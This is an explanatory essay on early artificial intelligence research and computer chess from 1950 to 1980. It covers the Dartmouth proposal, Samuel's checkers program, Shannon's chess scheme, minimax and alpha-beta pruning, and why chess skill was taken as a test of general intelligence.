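# Early computer chess, overoptimistic forecasts of machine intelligence, and Moravec's paradox

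## Artificial intelligence research between 1950 and 1980

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a field of research in the 1950s, when a few mathematicians, engineers and social scientists began programming computers to do things that take intelligence when people do them. By the late 1970s, the field had made more progress in chess than in robot navigation. On February 20, 1977, Chess 4.5, a program from Northwestern University, won the Minnesota Open, a tournament for human players, with five wins and one loss. According to *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (Wall, 2020), it then qualified for the state championship, which it did not win. In 1979 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot at Stanford University, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs without human help.

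Hans Moravec, the doctoral student who programmed the Cart, had already noticed the pattern. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) counted the Minnesota result as progress but wrote that computers had disappointed most at the tasks "that humans do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning". This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox, which holds that machines do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess, and badly at tasks people find effortless, such as seeing and walking.

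### The Dartmouth workshop and the aims of the field

The field got its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which requested funds to bring ten people to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for two months in the summer of 1956. McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that researchers could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. Of the seven research topics they listed, only one touches on perception, by mentioning abstractions formed from sensory data, and none concerns movement.

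The ambition was general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, as people do. John McCarthy, who organized the workshop, later wrote that the ultimate goal was programs with all the intellectual abilities of humans, in notes defending his laboratory's military funding that survive in the SAILDART archive. Everyday work was much narrower. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, describes AI in practice as working out how to program tasks that people could do and computers could not. Researchers therefore took on one task at a time, and how much each success counted toward the larger goal was a matter of judgment.

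### The researchers and their funders

McCarthy dated the field from "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", a 1950 paper by Alan Turing, a British mathematician then at the University of Manchester. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) instead traces it to two papers on chess-playing machines published the same year by Claude Shannon, the Bell Telephone Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory. Shannon also co-signed the Dartmouth proposal, which the Rockefeller Foundation funded with $7,500. The Council doubts that McCarthy, a young assistant professor, would have got the foundation's attention without Shannon.

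In September 1957 McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, a mathematician with a doctoral thesis on neural nets, set up the Artificial Intelligence Project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By McCarthy's account, an MIT electronics laboratory funded by the military gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch", and in return they supervised some of its graduate students. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and founded the laboratory where Moravec later worked on the Cart. The field's other founding pair were Allen Newell, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the US Air Force had established, and Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. The Air Force and the Navy paid for most of Newell and Simon's work.

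AI research was small until 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for information processing. Its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, justified AI as a route to better military command and control, but he left researchers largely free to choose their problems. Project MAC, an ARPA program at MIT, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, which was about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant each year. ARPA concentrated its support on MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, and it was still paying for robots in the 1970s. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) lists DARPA, the National Science Foundation and NASA as the Cart's backers.

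### Symbols, search and heuristics

Most of these researchers worked within what is now called symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, which programs intelligence as rules that operate on symbols. The idea was not obvious in the early 1950s, when people used computers for arithmetic. Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*, recalled how his colleagues came to it. Newell was helping RAND simulate an Air Force radar station and had no way to produce realistic radar screens. He and Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer, got a primitive card-fed calculator to work out where the aircraft would be and print the result as a map. The marks on the map stood for airplanes rather than quantities. If a machine could move such marks according to rules, the marks could also stand for chess pieces or statements in logic.

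The rules mostly carried out searches. In his survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, submitted in October 1960, Minsky pointed out that any problem is in one sense trivial if a program can check whether a proposed answer is right, because the program can try every possible answer, but this can take too long.

A driver has to deliver parcels to four addresses and wants the shortest route. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and a program can measure them all. With ten addresses there are about 3.6 million orders, which a machine checking a million a second can finish in under four seconds. With twenty there are about 2.4 billion billion, and the same machine would need about 77,000 years. This exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger or a search gets deeper is called a combinatorial explosion. A machine a thousand times as fast would still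 need 77 years, and two more addresses would increase that to about 36,000 years.

The driver can instead use the cruder method of always going to the nearest unvisited address. For 20 addresses, this means comparing 20 distances, then 19, and so on, for a total of 210. The resulting route is usually tolerable, but it can be poor, because the driver may skip an outlying address early on and have to make a long trip back to it at the end. A rule of thumb like this, which shortens a search without guaranteeing the best answer, is called a heuristic. Minsky thought occasional failures were acceptable if performance improved overall, and he saw no alternative for chess, where he put the number of move choices at about 10<sup>120</sup>.

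He also noted an important restriction. Most of the experiments so far had dealt with well-defined problems, which come with a systematic way to decide whether a solution is acceptable. Games and theorem proving fit this description, and so does the delivery problem, but only because somebody has already turned the streets and houses into a list of addresses and distances.

### The Logic Theorist, the General Problem Solver and Samuel's checkers program

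In early 1955 Newell moved to Pittsburgh to program a chess machine with Simon and Shaw. They switched from chess to geometry and then to logic "for various technical and accidental reasons", as Simon put it, and created the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs. They worked through the program by hand in December 1955 and had it running on RAND's computer in the summer of 1956.

The program could work backward from the statement it had to prove. To prove B, it searched the axioms and the theorems it had already proved for a statement of the form "if A, then B". If it found one, it tried to prove A in the same way, continuing until it reached a statement already established. It used heuristics to select candidates that resembled the goal closely enough to be worth trying. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that the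 program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. For one theorem, the program's proof was better than the printed one.

The same page describes the Logic Theorist as having the ability of a talented mathematician, which seems too generous. The theorems it proved are elementary ones about "and", "or", "not" and "if", and a truth table can routinely settle whether any such statement holds. The program's method was new because it found proofs by selective search, as a student might. A working program also persuaded people in a way that a description would not have.

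The General Problem Solver, the successor to the Logic Theorist, first ran in 1957. That summer Newell and Simon studied the record of one person thinking aloud while solving logic problems, and drew from it a procedure they called means-ends analysis. The problem solver compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, looks up an action known to reduce that kind of difference, and applies it. For somebody in Boston who wants to be in Chicago, the difference is distance, and a flight reduces it. The flight requires being at the airport, so getting to the airport becomes a subgoal, to which the same procedure applies.

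The same loop handled problems in several domains, which is why the program was called "general". But for each domain, a person first had to supply a representation of the problem, the available actions, and information about which actions reduced which differences. In later research, the program could work out some of the actions and information about their effects for itself. Simon recalled that it also tended to descend through subgoal after subgoal, with no way for the top levels to regain control.

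Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote a checkers program that could learn. It rated a position by adding up weighted features of the board, and it adjusted the weights with experience. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that the program needed only 8 or 10 hours of machine time to learn to play better than the person who wrote it. Samuel had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features whose weights it had to find. After the program's television debut in 1956, IBM's president, Thomas Watson, arranged a showing for shareholders and correctly predicted that it would raise the share price by fifteen points.

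The fame of Arthur Samuel's checkers program rests on a single game, which it won in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. In the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Jonathan Schaeffer, who later wrote the much stronger checkers program Chinook, says Nealey had no tournament results to justify that description. According to Schaeffer, the game was a draw until Nealey made a beginner's mistake, and the program then made a blunder that should have let him escape. Nealey won one game and drew five in a rematch by mail the following year. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contestants for the world championship and lost all eight. Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it still could not outplay masters.

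By then the correction made little difference. Magazines kept calling checkers a solved game through the 1970s, and when Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian funding council had turned down his checkers research, an official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" The program's reputation for mastery came from a press release and a win over one weak opponent, though Samuel's learning method was a real achievement.

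### The computers

Samuel's 1959 program ran on an IBM 704, a typical large research computer of the late 1950s. *cpu performance*, GSI's table of historical machines, lists it with a memory of 32,000 words of 36 bits each. In the 1970s the standard machine for AI was Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10, whose early model cost about half a million dollars new. Engineers measure the speed of such machines in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Sources differ on the speed of the PDP-10 that drove the Cart. Carnegie Mellon University's *Stanford Cart in 1979* gives a million calculations a second, while *1960*, a web history of the robot, gives about 2.5 MIPS. The laptop figures below are rounded.

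| Machine | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 704, late 1950s | about 40,000 | about 0.15 megabytes |
| PDP-10 (later model), 1970s | 1 to 2.5 million | about 1.2 megabytes for one program |
| Ordinary laptop, 2026 | about 100 billion | 16,000 megabytes |

Chess programmers often had better hardware than this. Chess 4.5 won in Minnesota on a Control Data Cyber 176, which Moravec reckoned was about 20 times as fast as the computers that had played chess before, and the largest scientific machines of the day ran at about 100 times the speed of the early PDP-10. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, argued that the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because laboratories bought more and cheaper machines as funding fell. Chess was the visible exception, since its prestige attracted computer companies. His figure looks high for the beginning of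 that period (the IBM 7094 that played Nealey by mail managed about 250,000 additions a second), but the chess program of the late 1970s did run on a faster machine than the robot. Hardware explains only part of the contrast, though. Even if the Cart had spent all five hours computing, a computer 100 times as fast would still have taken three minutes to get it across a room that a person crosses in seconds.

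Researchers disagreed about whether hardware was holding back machine intelligence. The Dartmouth proposal said the main obstacle was programmers' inability to take full advantage of the machines they had, and McCarthy continued to hold that view. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that McCarthy, his adviser, wrote that existing computers were adequate and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec, who was trying to program a PDP-10 to see, had concluded by the early 1970s that the machine was hopelessly slow for the task.

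### Chronology

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing publishes "Computing Machinery and Intelligence"; Shannon publishes a design for a chess program |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop meets; the Logic Theorist runs |
| 1957 | Simon forecasts that a computer will be world chess champion within ten years |
| 1962 | ARPA opens its information processing office; Samuel's program beats Nealey |
| 1965 | The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacks the field's claims in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* |
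| 1966 | The Stanford Research Institute starts the AI center that builds the robot Shakey |
| 1973 | The mathematician James Lighthill's critical report leads to cuts in British AI research; DARPA begins cutting academic AI research in the United States |
| 1977 | Chess 4.5 wins the Minnesota Open |
| 1979 | The Stanford Cart crosses a room in about five hours |
| 1988 | Moravec sets out his paradox and an explanation of it in *Mind Children* |
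| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue defeats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov |

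## Why chess was taken as a test of intelligence

Some researchers used chess to try to prove that a machine could think, some to model how people think, and some to run experiments on a convenient problem. A win over a strong player would mean something different in each case, but the early papers often mix these purposes.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) chose chess mostly because it was a convenient problem. He conceded that it was "perhaps of no practical importance" but hoped that a good chess program would help with more important tasks, such as routing telephone calls, translating between languages and orchestrating a melody. He thought these tasks resembled chess because a program for any of them would have to work on things other than numbers, use something like judgment along with trial and error, and produce answers that were better or worse instead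 of simply right or wrong.

He gave four reasons for starting with chess:

1. The rules define exactly which moves a player may make and what the goal is.
2. The problem is neither trivial nor too difficult to solve satisfactorily.
3. People generally believe that skillful play requires thinking.
4. Chess has a discrete structure, which suits a digital computer.

Only one of Shannon's reasons for choosing chess connected the game with intelligence, namely the common opinion that playing it skillfully required thinking. Shannon did not defend this opinion, but he argued that if a machine played skillfully, people would have to either admit that mechanized thinking was possible or "further restrict" what they meant by thinking.

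People were already restricting what they counted as thinking. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could always force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. A beginner has to think hard to win that ending, but Claude Shannon considered it a relatively simple problem for a machine because the designer can write down explicit rules for it. Few people who knew the rules would have credited the machine with thought. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later reacted similarly to IBM's Deep Blue, saying he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He compared the machine's play to flying without flapping one's wings.

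The dilemma is sound but modest, because somebody who accepts that a chess machine thinks has accepted only that it thinks about chess. Shannon likewise wrote in the February 1950 issue of Scientific American that a chess program could illustrate "some of the possibilities" for a thinking machine, and added that its chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes.

### Chess as a model of human thought

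In their 1958 paper on chess programs, Newell, Shaw and Simon called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and wrote that anybody who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, attributes this line to a 1973 article by Simon and the psychologist William Chase, but it was already in the 1958 paper. The three singled out chess because it has no dice or cards to obscure the contest, players can analyze it without ever fully understanding it, and two centuries of intensive study had not exhausted it.

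Ensmenger points out that Newell and Simon also wanted the machine to make its good moves for the right reasons, and valued chess as a way to simulate human thought, although the line taken alone suggests that any winning machine would be enough. On that view, a program reaches the core of human intellect only if it chooses moves roughly as people do. Tournament results can't establish that, so a researcher would need to compare the program's steps with a record of a person thinking, as Newell and Simon did for the General Problem Solver.

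The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had recorded chess masters thinking aloud while they chose a move. In one experiment, which Shannon describes, the master considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions in total. A program that looked at every possibility for three moves on each side would have to evaluate about a billion positions. Anybody who wants to model the master has to explain how 44 positions are enough. A program that found the same move by searching all billion might play just as well, but it would not help explain how the master managed with so few.

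Shannon expected a program that selected its lines of play, as masters do, to beat one that examined everything, because selection was more efficient. But he denied that programmers should design the strategy "in our own image". He wanted it to fit the computer, which was fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition. Ensmenger's description of Shannon as favoring a program that imitated human players is therefore only partly right.

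### Chess as a fruit fly

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the expensive computer time he was using for correspondence chess at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics. According to Ensmenger, he answered that chess was the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, a reference to the fruit fly that geneticists used in many of their experiments. Ensmenger adds that nobody is quite sure what Kronrod meant.

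McCarthy explained the comparison in a note, *Chess as the Drosophila of artificial intelligence* (1982). Better elephants would be more useful than better fruit flies, he wrote, but fruit flies produce a new generation in a week and a bottle holds a thousand of them. In the same way, AI researchers should choose problems that suit experiments, whether or not the solutions are useful. He listed three advantages of chess:

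- Researchers can compare a program's performance with a person's fairly easily.
- There are many problem positions for which they can check whether the program found the right move.
- Chess involves only some of the intellectual mechanisms that general intelligence requires.

McCarthy counted the last item as an advantage because he thought AI had turned out to be a difficult science, so researchers should study the mechanisms separately where they could. He warned that the same feature would be a disadvantage if anybody proposed chess as the only problem for experiments. His view is close to the opposite of the claim that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect.

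Geneticists could learn about elephants from fruit flies because both species inherit traits through genes on chromosomes. The comparison with chess holds only if the mechanisms that make a chess program work are also useful for other tasks. Researchers have to establish this for each mechanism, and they can't do so from a program's rating, because a program can win with a method that is useful for nothing else. Even a losing program can be a good experiment if its programmer learns why it lost.

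In *Chess as the Drosophila of artificial intelligence*, McCarthy complained that most chess programmers had sporting or commercial motives and often published nothing about their methods. Funders were also nervous about chess research. One sponsor of a thesis that used chess to study pattern matching asked the researchers not to acknowledge its support in the published paper. In *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (1989), McCarthy repeated that chess programmers had rarely pursued scientific objectives.

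### Prestige, programmers and ratings

Chess had social advantages over other games. Its clear rules and clear winners don't explain why researchers preferred it, because checkers, Nim and Go have these too, as Ensmenger notes. Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess ended up narrowing AI research.

One reason was prestige, since Europeans had long treated chess as a high point of intellectual achievement. Chess machines had fascinated them since 1770, when Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, a supposed automaton with a human player hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe argued that it had to contain a person because it sometimes lost, and a true machine would always win. Shannon pointed out that this doesn't follow, because a machine that always wins is much harder to design than one that sometimes wins.

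The Computer History Museum traces the founders' interest in games to a philosophical tradition, beginning with Aristotle, that ranked logic and problem solving above bodily, emotional and social skills. This explanation fits the Dartmouth proposal's neglect of perception and movement, but it is hard to test, and there are simpler ones. Many of the people who built computers just liked chess. Turing and Shannon were keen amateurs, and IBM's earliest programmers included a US Open champion. Employers also looked for such people. Ensmenger quotes a 1965 article on hiring programmers that recommended looking for "the chess player, the solver of mathematical puzzles".

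Chess players had also developed much of what researchers needed for experiments. They had recorded centuries of games in a notation that programmers could easily feed to a computer. Correspondence players were used to opponents they never saw. Tournaments had procedures for settling disputes, and from the 1960s the US Chess Federation used the Elo rating, a measure of playing strength calculated from results against rated opponents. *Computers and chess masters* describes this objective measure of skill as one of the main attractions of chess for psychologists. It was at least as attractive to programmers, who could use it to show that their programs had improved from one year to the next, while researchers working on language or deductive reasoning had nothing comparable.

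### The argument from chess to general intelligence

None of these authors wrote out a full argument that a chess machine would have general intelligence. Shannon reported a common belief about thinking, and Newell, Shaw and Simon hedged with "would seem". But Ensmenger found that people in computing simply assumed that mastery of chess and general intelligence were the same thing. The argument behind that assumption seems to be something like this:

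1. People need general intelligence to play chess well.
2. Anything that plays chess well has whatever people need in order to play it well.
3. A computer can play chess well.
4. So a computer can have general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises. In 1950 it was uncertain whether a computer could play chess well, but computers eventually did, so the argument now depends on the claim about people and the step from people to machines.

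### Chess skill and intelligence in people

If playing chess well requires general intelligence, better players should generally score higher on intelligence tests. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) tested this by combining 19 studies with 1,779 participants. The average correlation between chess skill and four broad abilities (reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed) was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Squaring the correlation shows that about 6% of the variation in chess skill goes along with variation in ability.

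Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) later found that they had misapplied a statistical formula, and published a correction under the same title. The average correlation fell to 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The results for reasoning and short-term memory remained statistically significant, but those for acquired knowledge and processing speed did not.

The relationship seems to be weaker among better players. In the original analysis, the correlation between reasoning and chess skill was 0.32 for unranked players and 0.14 for ranked ones. It was 0.32 for young players and 0.11 for adults. Because all the adults were ranked and most of the young players were not, Burgoyne and colleagues could not separate the effect of age from that of skill. The ranked players' ratings also varied less than those of chess players in general, which tends to lower a correlation. The result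 for full IQ tests was 0.10, but it came from only six correlations. Leaving out one of them, a strongly negative result from an elite group of young players, raised it to 0.24.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players exceed non-players in overall cognitive ability by half a standard deviation, which would place the average player above about 69% of non-players. Chess need not have caused this gap, since people with more ability may be more likely to take up the game and do well at it, as *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* notes. A more recent comparison, *The effect of chess on cognition*, matched 19 players with 19 non-players of similar general knowledge and found a significant difference on one of 27 measures. Chance alone would produce about one such difference on average, but the groups were too small to rule out moderate effects.

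So general ability helps people play chess, probably most when they are learning, but other things account for most of the difference between players. An early start may be one of them. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study by Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli in which players who started by age 12 had a 24% chance of reaching international level, compared with 2% for those who started later.

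This weakens the popular idea that a grandmaster must be a genius, but it doesn't refute the claim that people need general intelligence to play well. Everyone in these studies had general intelligence in the sense that matters for AI. They could all, for instance, learn a new game from an explanation and understand a psychologist's instructions. The correlations measure whether people with more of this ability tend to play better, so they can't show how someone with none of it would play.

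### Why the human evidence does not carry over to machines

Even if the correlation between chess skill and reasoning ability had been 0.9, a psychologist could have used a chess rating to estimate a person's reasoning ability fairly well, but would have had no basis for doing the same with a computer. Chess skill goes with other abilities in people because each person uses the same memory and reasoning for chess, schoolwork and everything else, but a programmer can build a chess machine with only the parts that chess needs.

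Nim shows how far apart performance and general ability can be. Players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, as many as they like from a single pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A newcomer has to reason several turns ahead. A machine can use a rule that Shannon describes: write each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is losing. Otherwise that player can win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 the count looks like this:

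| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 matches | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 matches | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 matches | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The twos column is odd, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of 3. This leaves piles of 1, 4 and 5, and every column is now even. Any move the opponent makes will turn at least one column odd, and the first player can then make them all even again. At the New York World's Fair, Westinghouse exhibited a machine that played Nim perfectly. It would beat any person who didn't know the rule, but it had no general intelligence. So a machine can play a game well without having the abilities people need to play it.

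A defender of the argument can reply that nobody knows a formula like this for chess, and Shannon thought there probably never would be one. There are also too many possible games to play through them all, so a successful program would have to do something cleverer. In the 1950s it was reasonable to suspect that this would involve abilities useful well beyond chess. This is a better argument, but it rests on a guess about which methods would work. Shannon's proposal gave some reason to doubt that guess, because he expected a computer to make up for poor recognition with speed and accuracy.

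Shannon's first reason for choosing chess raises a further problem. Chess is a closed domain, meaning a task whose rules, possible states and measure of success are fully specified. Shannon represented the board as 64 numbers between −6 and 6, one for each square, with a few more for details such as whose turn it was. This made the problem manageable, but it also meant that the programmer had already decided everything that could matter. General intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar tasks, where nobody has decided this in advance. A program that played brilliantly with those numbers would still have had no way to find the pieces on a real board.

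## How chess programs work, and how well they played by 1978

Once a programmer has turned the chessboard into numbers, the program needs to list the legal moves, score the positions they lead to, and use the scores to choose a move. In 1950, Shannon described a way to do this, before he had a computer to try it on. Deep Blue still used versions of the same steps when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

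### Listing moves and scoring positions

In Shannon's scheme, White's pieces are positive numbers, Black's are negative, and an empty square is 0. To list the moves of a white bishop, the program steps along a diagonal one square at a time. If the next square holds a 0, the program lists that move and keeps going. If it holds a negative number, the program lists the capture and stops. If it holds a positive number, or the board ends, the program stops without listing anything. It then does the same for the other three diagonals. Each kind of piece has its own routine. After running them, the program tries every listed move and throws out those that would leave its king in check.

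These routines are enough to play legal chess by choosing moves at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and usually won in four or five moves.

To do better, the program needs an evaluation function, which is a formula that turns a position into a number. Positive numbers favor White and negative ones favor Black. Shannon's example subtracts Black's count of each feature from White's, multiplies the difference by a weight, and adds up the results:

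| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
| Legal move | 0.1 |

The king gets 200 points so that losing it outweighs everything else.

Suppose White is a rook ahead but a bishop and a pawn behind. That gives 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. If White also has one more isolated pawn than Black (−0.5) and eight more legal moves (+0.8), the total is +1.3, or a little more than a pawn in White's favor.

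An evaluation function is a heuristic. Shannon called some of his weights rough estimates and thought that any chess principle probably had counterexamples. The formula also doesn't account for what will happen next, so White's queen still counts for 9 points even if Black is about to capture it. Programs deal with this by looking ahead.

### Minimax

A program looks ahead by building a game tree, which contains the positions reachable from the current one and branches at each possible move. Programmers measure the tree's depth in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so a move by each side makes two plies. According to Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991), Samuel introduced the word in his 1959 checkers paper.

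Here is a tree two plies deep. White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the evaluation function has scored the nine positions at the end.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Score after Black's third reply | Score passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +9 | +4 | −2 |
| C | 0 | +5 | +4 | 0 |

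Move B wins a queen if Black plays the second reply, but Black will prefer the first, which leaves White two pawns down. The program therefore gives each of White's moves the lowest score in its row, then picks the move with the highest score, which is A. This method, called minimax, assumes that each side will always pick what is best for itself.

In a deeper tree, the program also scores only the positions at the bottom. It passes the scores up one ply at a time, taking the lowest where Black is to move and the highest where White is. A program that could build the tree to the end of the game would not need an evaluation function, because every branch would end in a win, a loss or a draw. Shannon imagined two players who could do this. They would look at the pieces for a moment, and then one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

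### Why a program can't search to the end of the game

Shannon estimated the size of the full tree. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 30 × 30, or roughly 1,000, possibilities. A game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which makes 1,000<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>120</sup>, possible games. He wrote that a machine checking one game every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. This is true, but the bound is far too low, since 10<sup>120</sup> microseconds is about 3 × 10<sup>106</sup> years.

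He also considered a dictionary that listed the right move for every position, which would need about 10<sup>43</sup> entries. That is far fewer than the number of games, because many different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, but it is still far too many to list.

The combinatorial explosion is a problem even for short searches. Marsland uses an average of 35 moves per position, so each extra ply multiplies the work by 35. A tree four plies deep has 35<sup>4</sup> = 1,500,625 end positions, and one six plies deep has about 1.8 billion.

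### Alpha-beta pruning

A program can skip most of these positions without changing its choice of move. In the example above, suppose the program has worked out that move A is worth +1. It starts on move B and finds that Black's first reply leads to −2. Black can therefore hold White to −2 or worse, so B can't be better than A whatever the other two replies lead to, and the program skips them. It then starts on C, finds a reply worth 0, and skips the other two replies there as well. It has scored five positions instead of nine and still chooses A.

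This method, alpha-beta pruning, skips branches of the game tree that cannot change the minimax choice. Newell, Shaw and Simon described a form of it in 1958. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, McCarthy, Samuel and the Soviet mathematician Alexander Brudno each invented it independently.

The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at the moves. If it had started with B, then taken C and finally A, it would have had to score all nine positions, because no reply to a later move would have been bad enough to rule that move out. With the best possible order, a tree with *b* moves per position and a depth of *d* plies requires

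b<sup>⌈d/2⌉</sup> + b<sup>⌊d/2⌋</sup> − 1

end positions, where the brackets mean rounding *d*/2 up and then down. For three moves and two plies this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as in the example. Marsland credits Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore with the most elegant proof.

| Depth in plies | End positions with plain minimax | End positions with alpha-beta and perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
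| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.3 trillion | 3,001,249 |

The saving is so large because the program can reject a move for White as soon as it finds one strong reply, whereas it has to check every reply to show that the move is good. So at about half the levels of the tree, the program needs to look at only one move in each position.

Programs cannot order moves perfectly, since a program that could always identify the best move would not need to search. But they can get fairly close by trying captures first and by using iterative deepening, in which the program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that did best in the previous search. With good pruning, an extra ply multiplies the work by about six (the square root of 35), so all the shallower searches together add only about a fifth to the work of the last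 one.

At best, alpha-beta pruning lets a program search about twice as deep in the same time, but the number of positions it must examine still grows exponentially with depth.

### The horizon effect

A program that stops at a fixed depth will sometimes stop in the middle of an exchange and misjudge the position. In Shannon's example, the last ply is White's capture of Black's queen, so the evaluation function scores White as 9 points ahead, although Black is about to take White's queen in return. His remedy was to score only quiet positions, with no captures or important checks pending, and to keep searching the others until they became quiet. Chess programmers later called this a quiescence search. Shannon suggested looking at least two moves ahead and never more than about ten.

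It helps with exchanges, but programs can still go wrong over anything that happens just beyond the last ply they examine. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. Suppose a program playing White searches four plies, and its bishop is trapped. Black needs one move to attack the bishop and another to capture it, so the capture falls on the fourth ply and every ordinary move scores −3. Giving check with a pawn scores −1, because Black has to take the pawn first, which delays the capture of the bishop until the sixth ply, outside the search. The program therefore gives up the pawn. On its next turn it faces the same threat and may give up another pawn for the same reason, but it eventually loses the bishop as well.

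Searching deeper moves the horizon further away, but there are always moves beyond it. Ensmenger shows a position that White can win in ten moves, but a search of fewer than 20 plies fails to find the win.

### Type A and Type B programs

Shannon distinguished two strategies. A Type A program searches every move to a fixed depth. A Type B program searches only promising moves and follows those until the position is quiet.

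He expected Type A programs to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side lead to a billion positions. Even if the program took only a microsecond for each, which he considered very optimistic, it would need more than 16 minutes per move. His Type B program would score every move by how much it deserved attention, with high scores for checks, captures and attacks. The score a move needed to be considered would rise as the search got deeper, so the program would consider all its own first moves but only the more forceful replies.

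Shannon warned that this screening must not throw out moves that only look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, because these are often very strong. Keeping such moves turned out to be the main difficulty. One oversight can lose a game, so a selective program has to be right about which moves to ignore nearly every time. If the screening keeps the move that matters in 95% of positions, the chance that it never fails in a 40-move game is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%. At 99%, the chance is about 67%.

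Alpha-beta pruning also made selective search much less necessary. Shannon's estimate of a billion positions was for a program that examined every branch. With perfect move ordering and 30 moves per position, alpha-beta needs to score only 53,999 end positions to search the same six plies, which would take his hypothetical machine about a twentieth of a second. Unlike Shannon's screening, this pruning is safe, because the program skips a move only after finding a reply that rules it out.

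Faster computers made full searches more practical. The best-known program of 1967, MIT's Mac Hack, examined about 10 positions a second, according to *MacHack Attack*, a history of the program on Chess.com. At that speed it could examine 1,800 positions in three minutes, a normal amount of time for one tournament move. A full search with perfect pruning could have reached three plies (1,259 end positions) but not four, and many simple tactics take longer than that. A Type B program was therefore a sensible choice on such a slow machine. By 1978 Northwestern's program examined 3,600 positions a second, or 648,000 in three minutes, which was more than enough for a full search of six plies.

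The Northwestern programmers, David Slate and Larry Atkin, switched from selective to full-width search in 1973, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*. Other programmers followed, including Blitz's. Blitz originally discarded some moves in every position, but Marsland writes that the time saved was often not worth the risk. Blitz's programmers switched to a full search when they got a faster computer, and the program won the 1983 world computer championship as Cray Blitz.

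Marsland's best evidence that search depth matters more than chess knowledge is a 1980 playoff for the same title. Belle, a machine built at Bell Laboratories with special chess circuits, convincingly beat Chaos, one of the few selective programs left. One playoff between programs on different hardware is weak evidence, though the results of the following years agree with it. Adding chess knowledge also makes a program search less deeply, because every extra term in the evaluation function takes time to compute at every end position. Shannon had not stressed this drawback. Ensmenger cites some evidence that programs played better the less they knew about chess.

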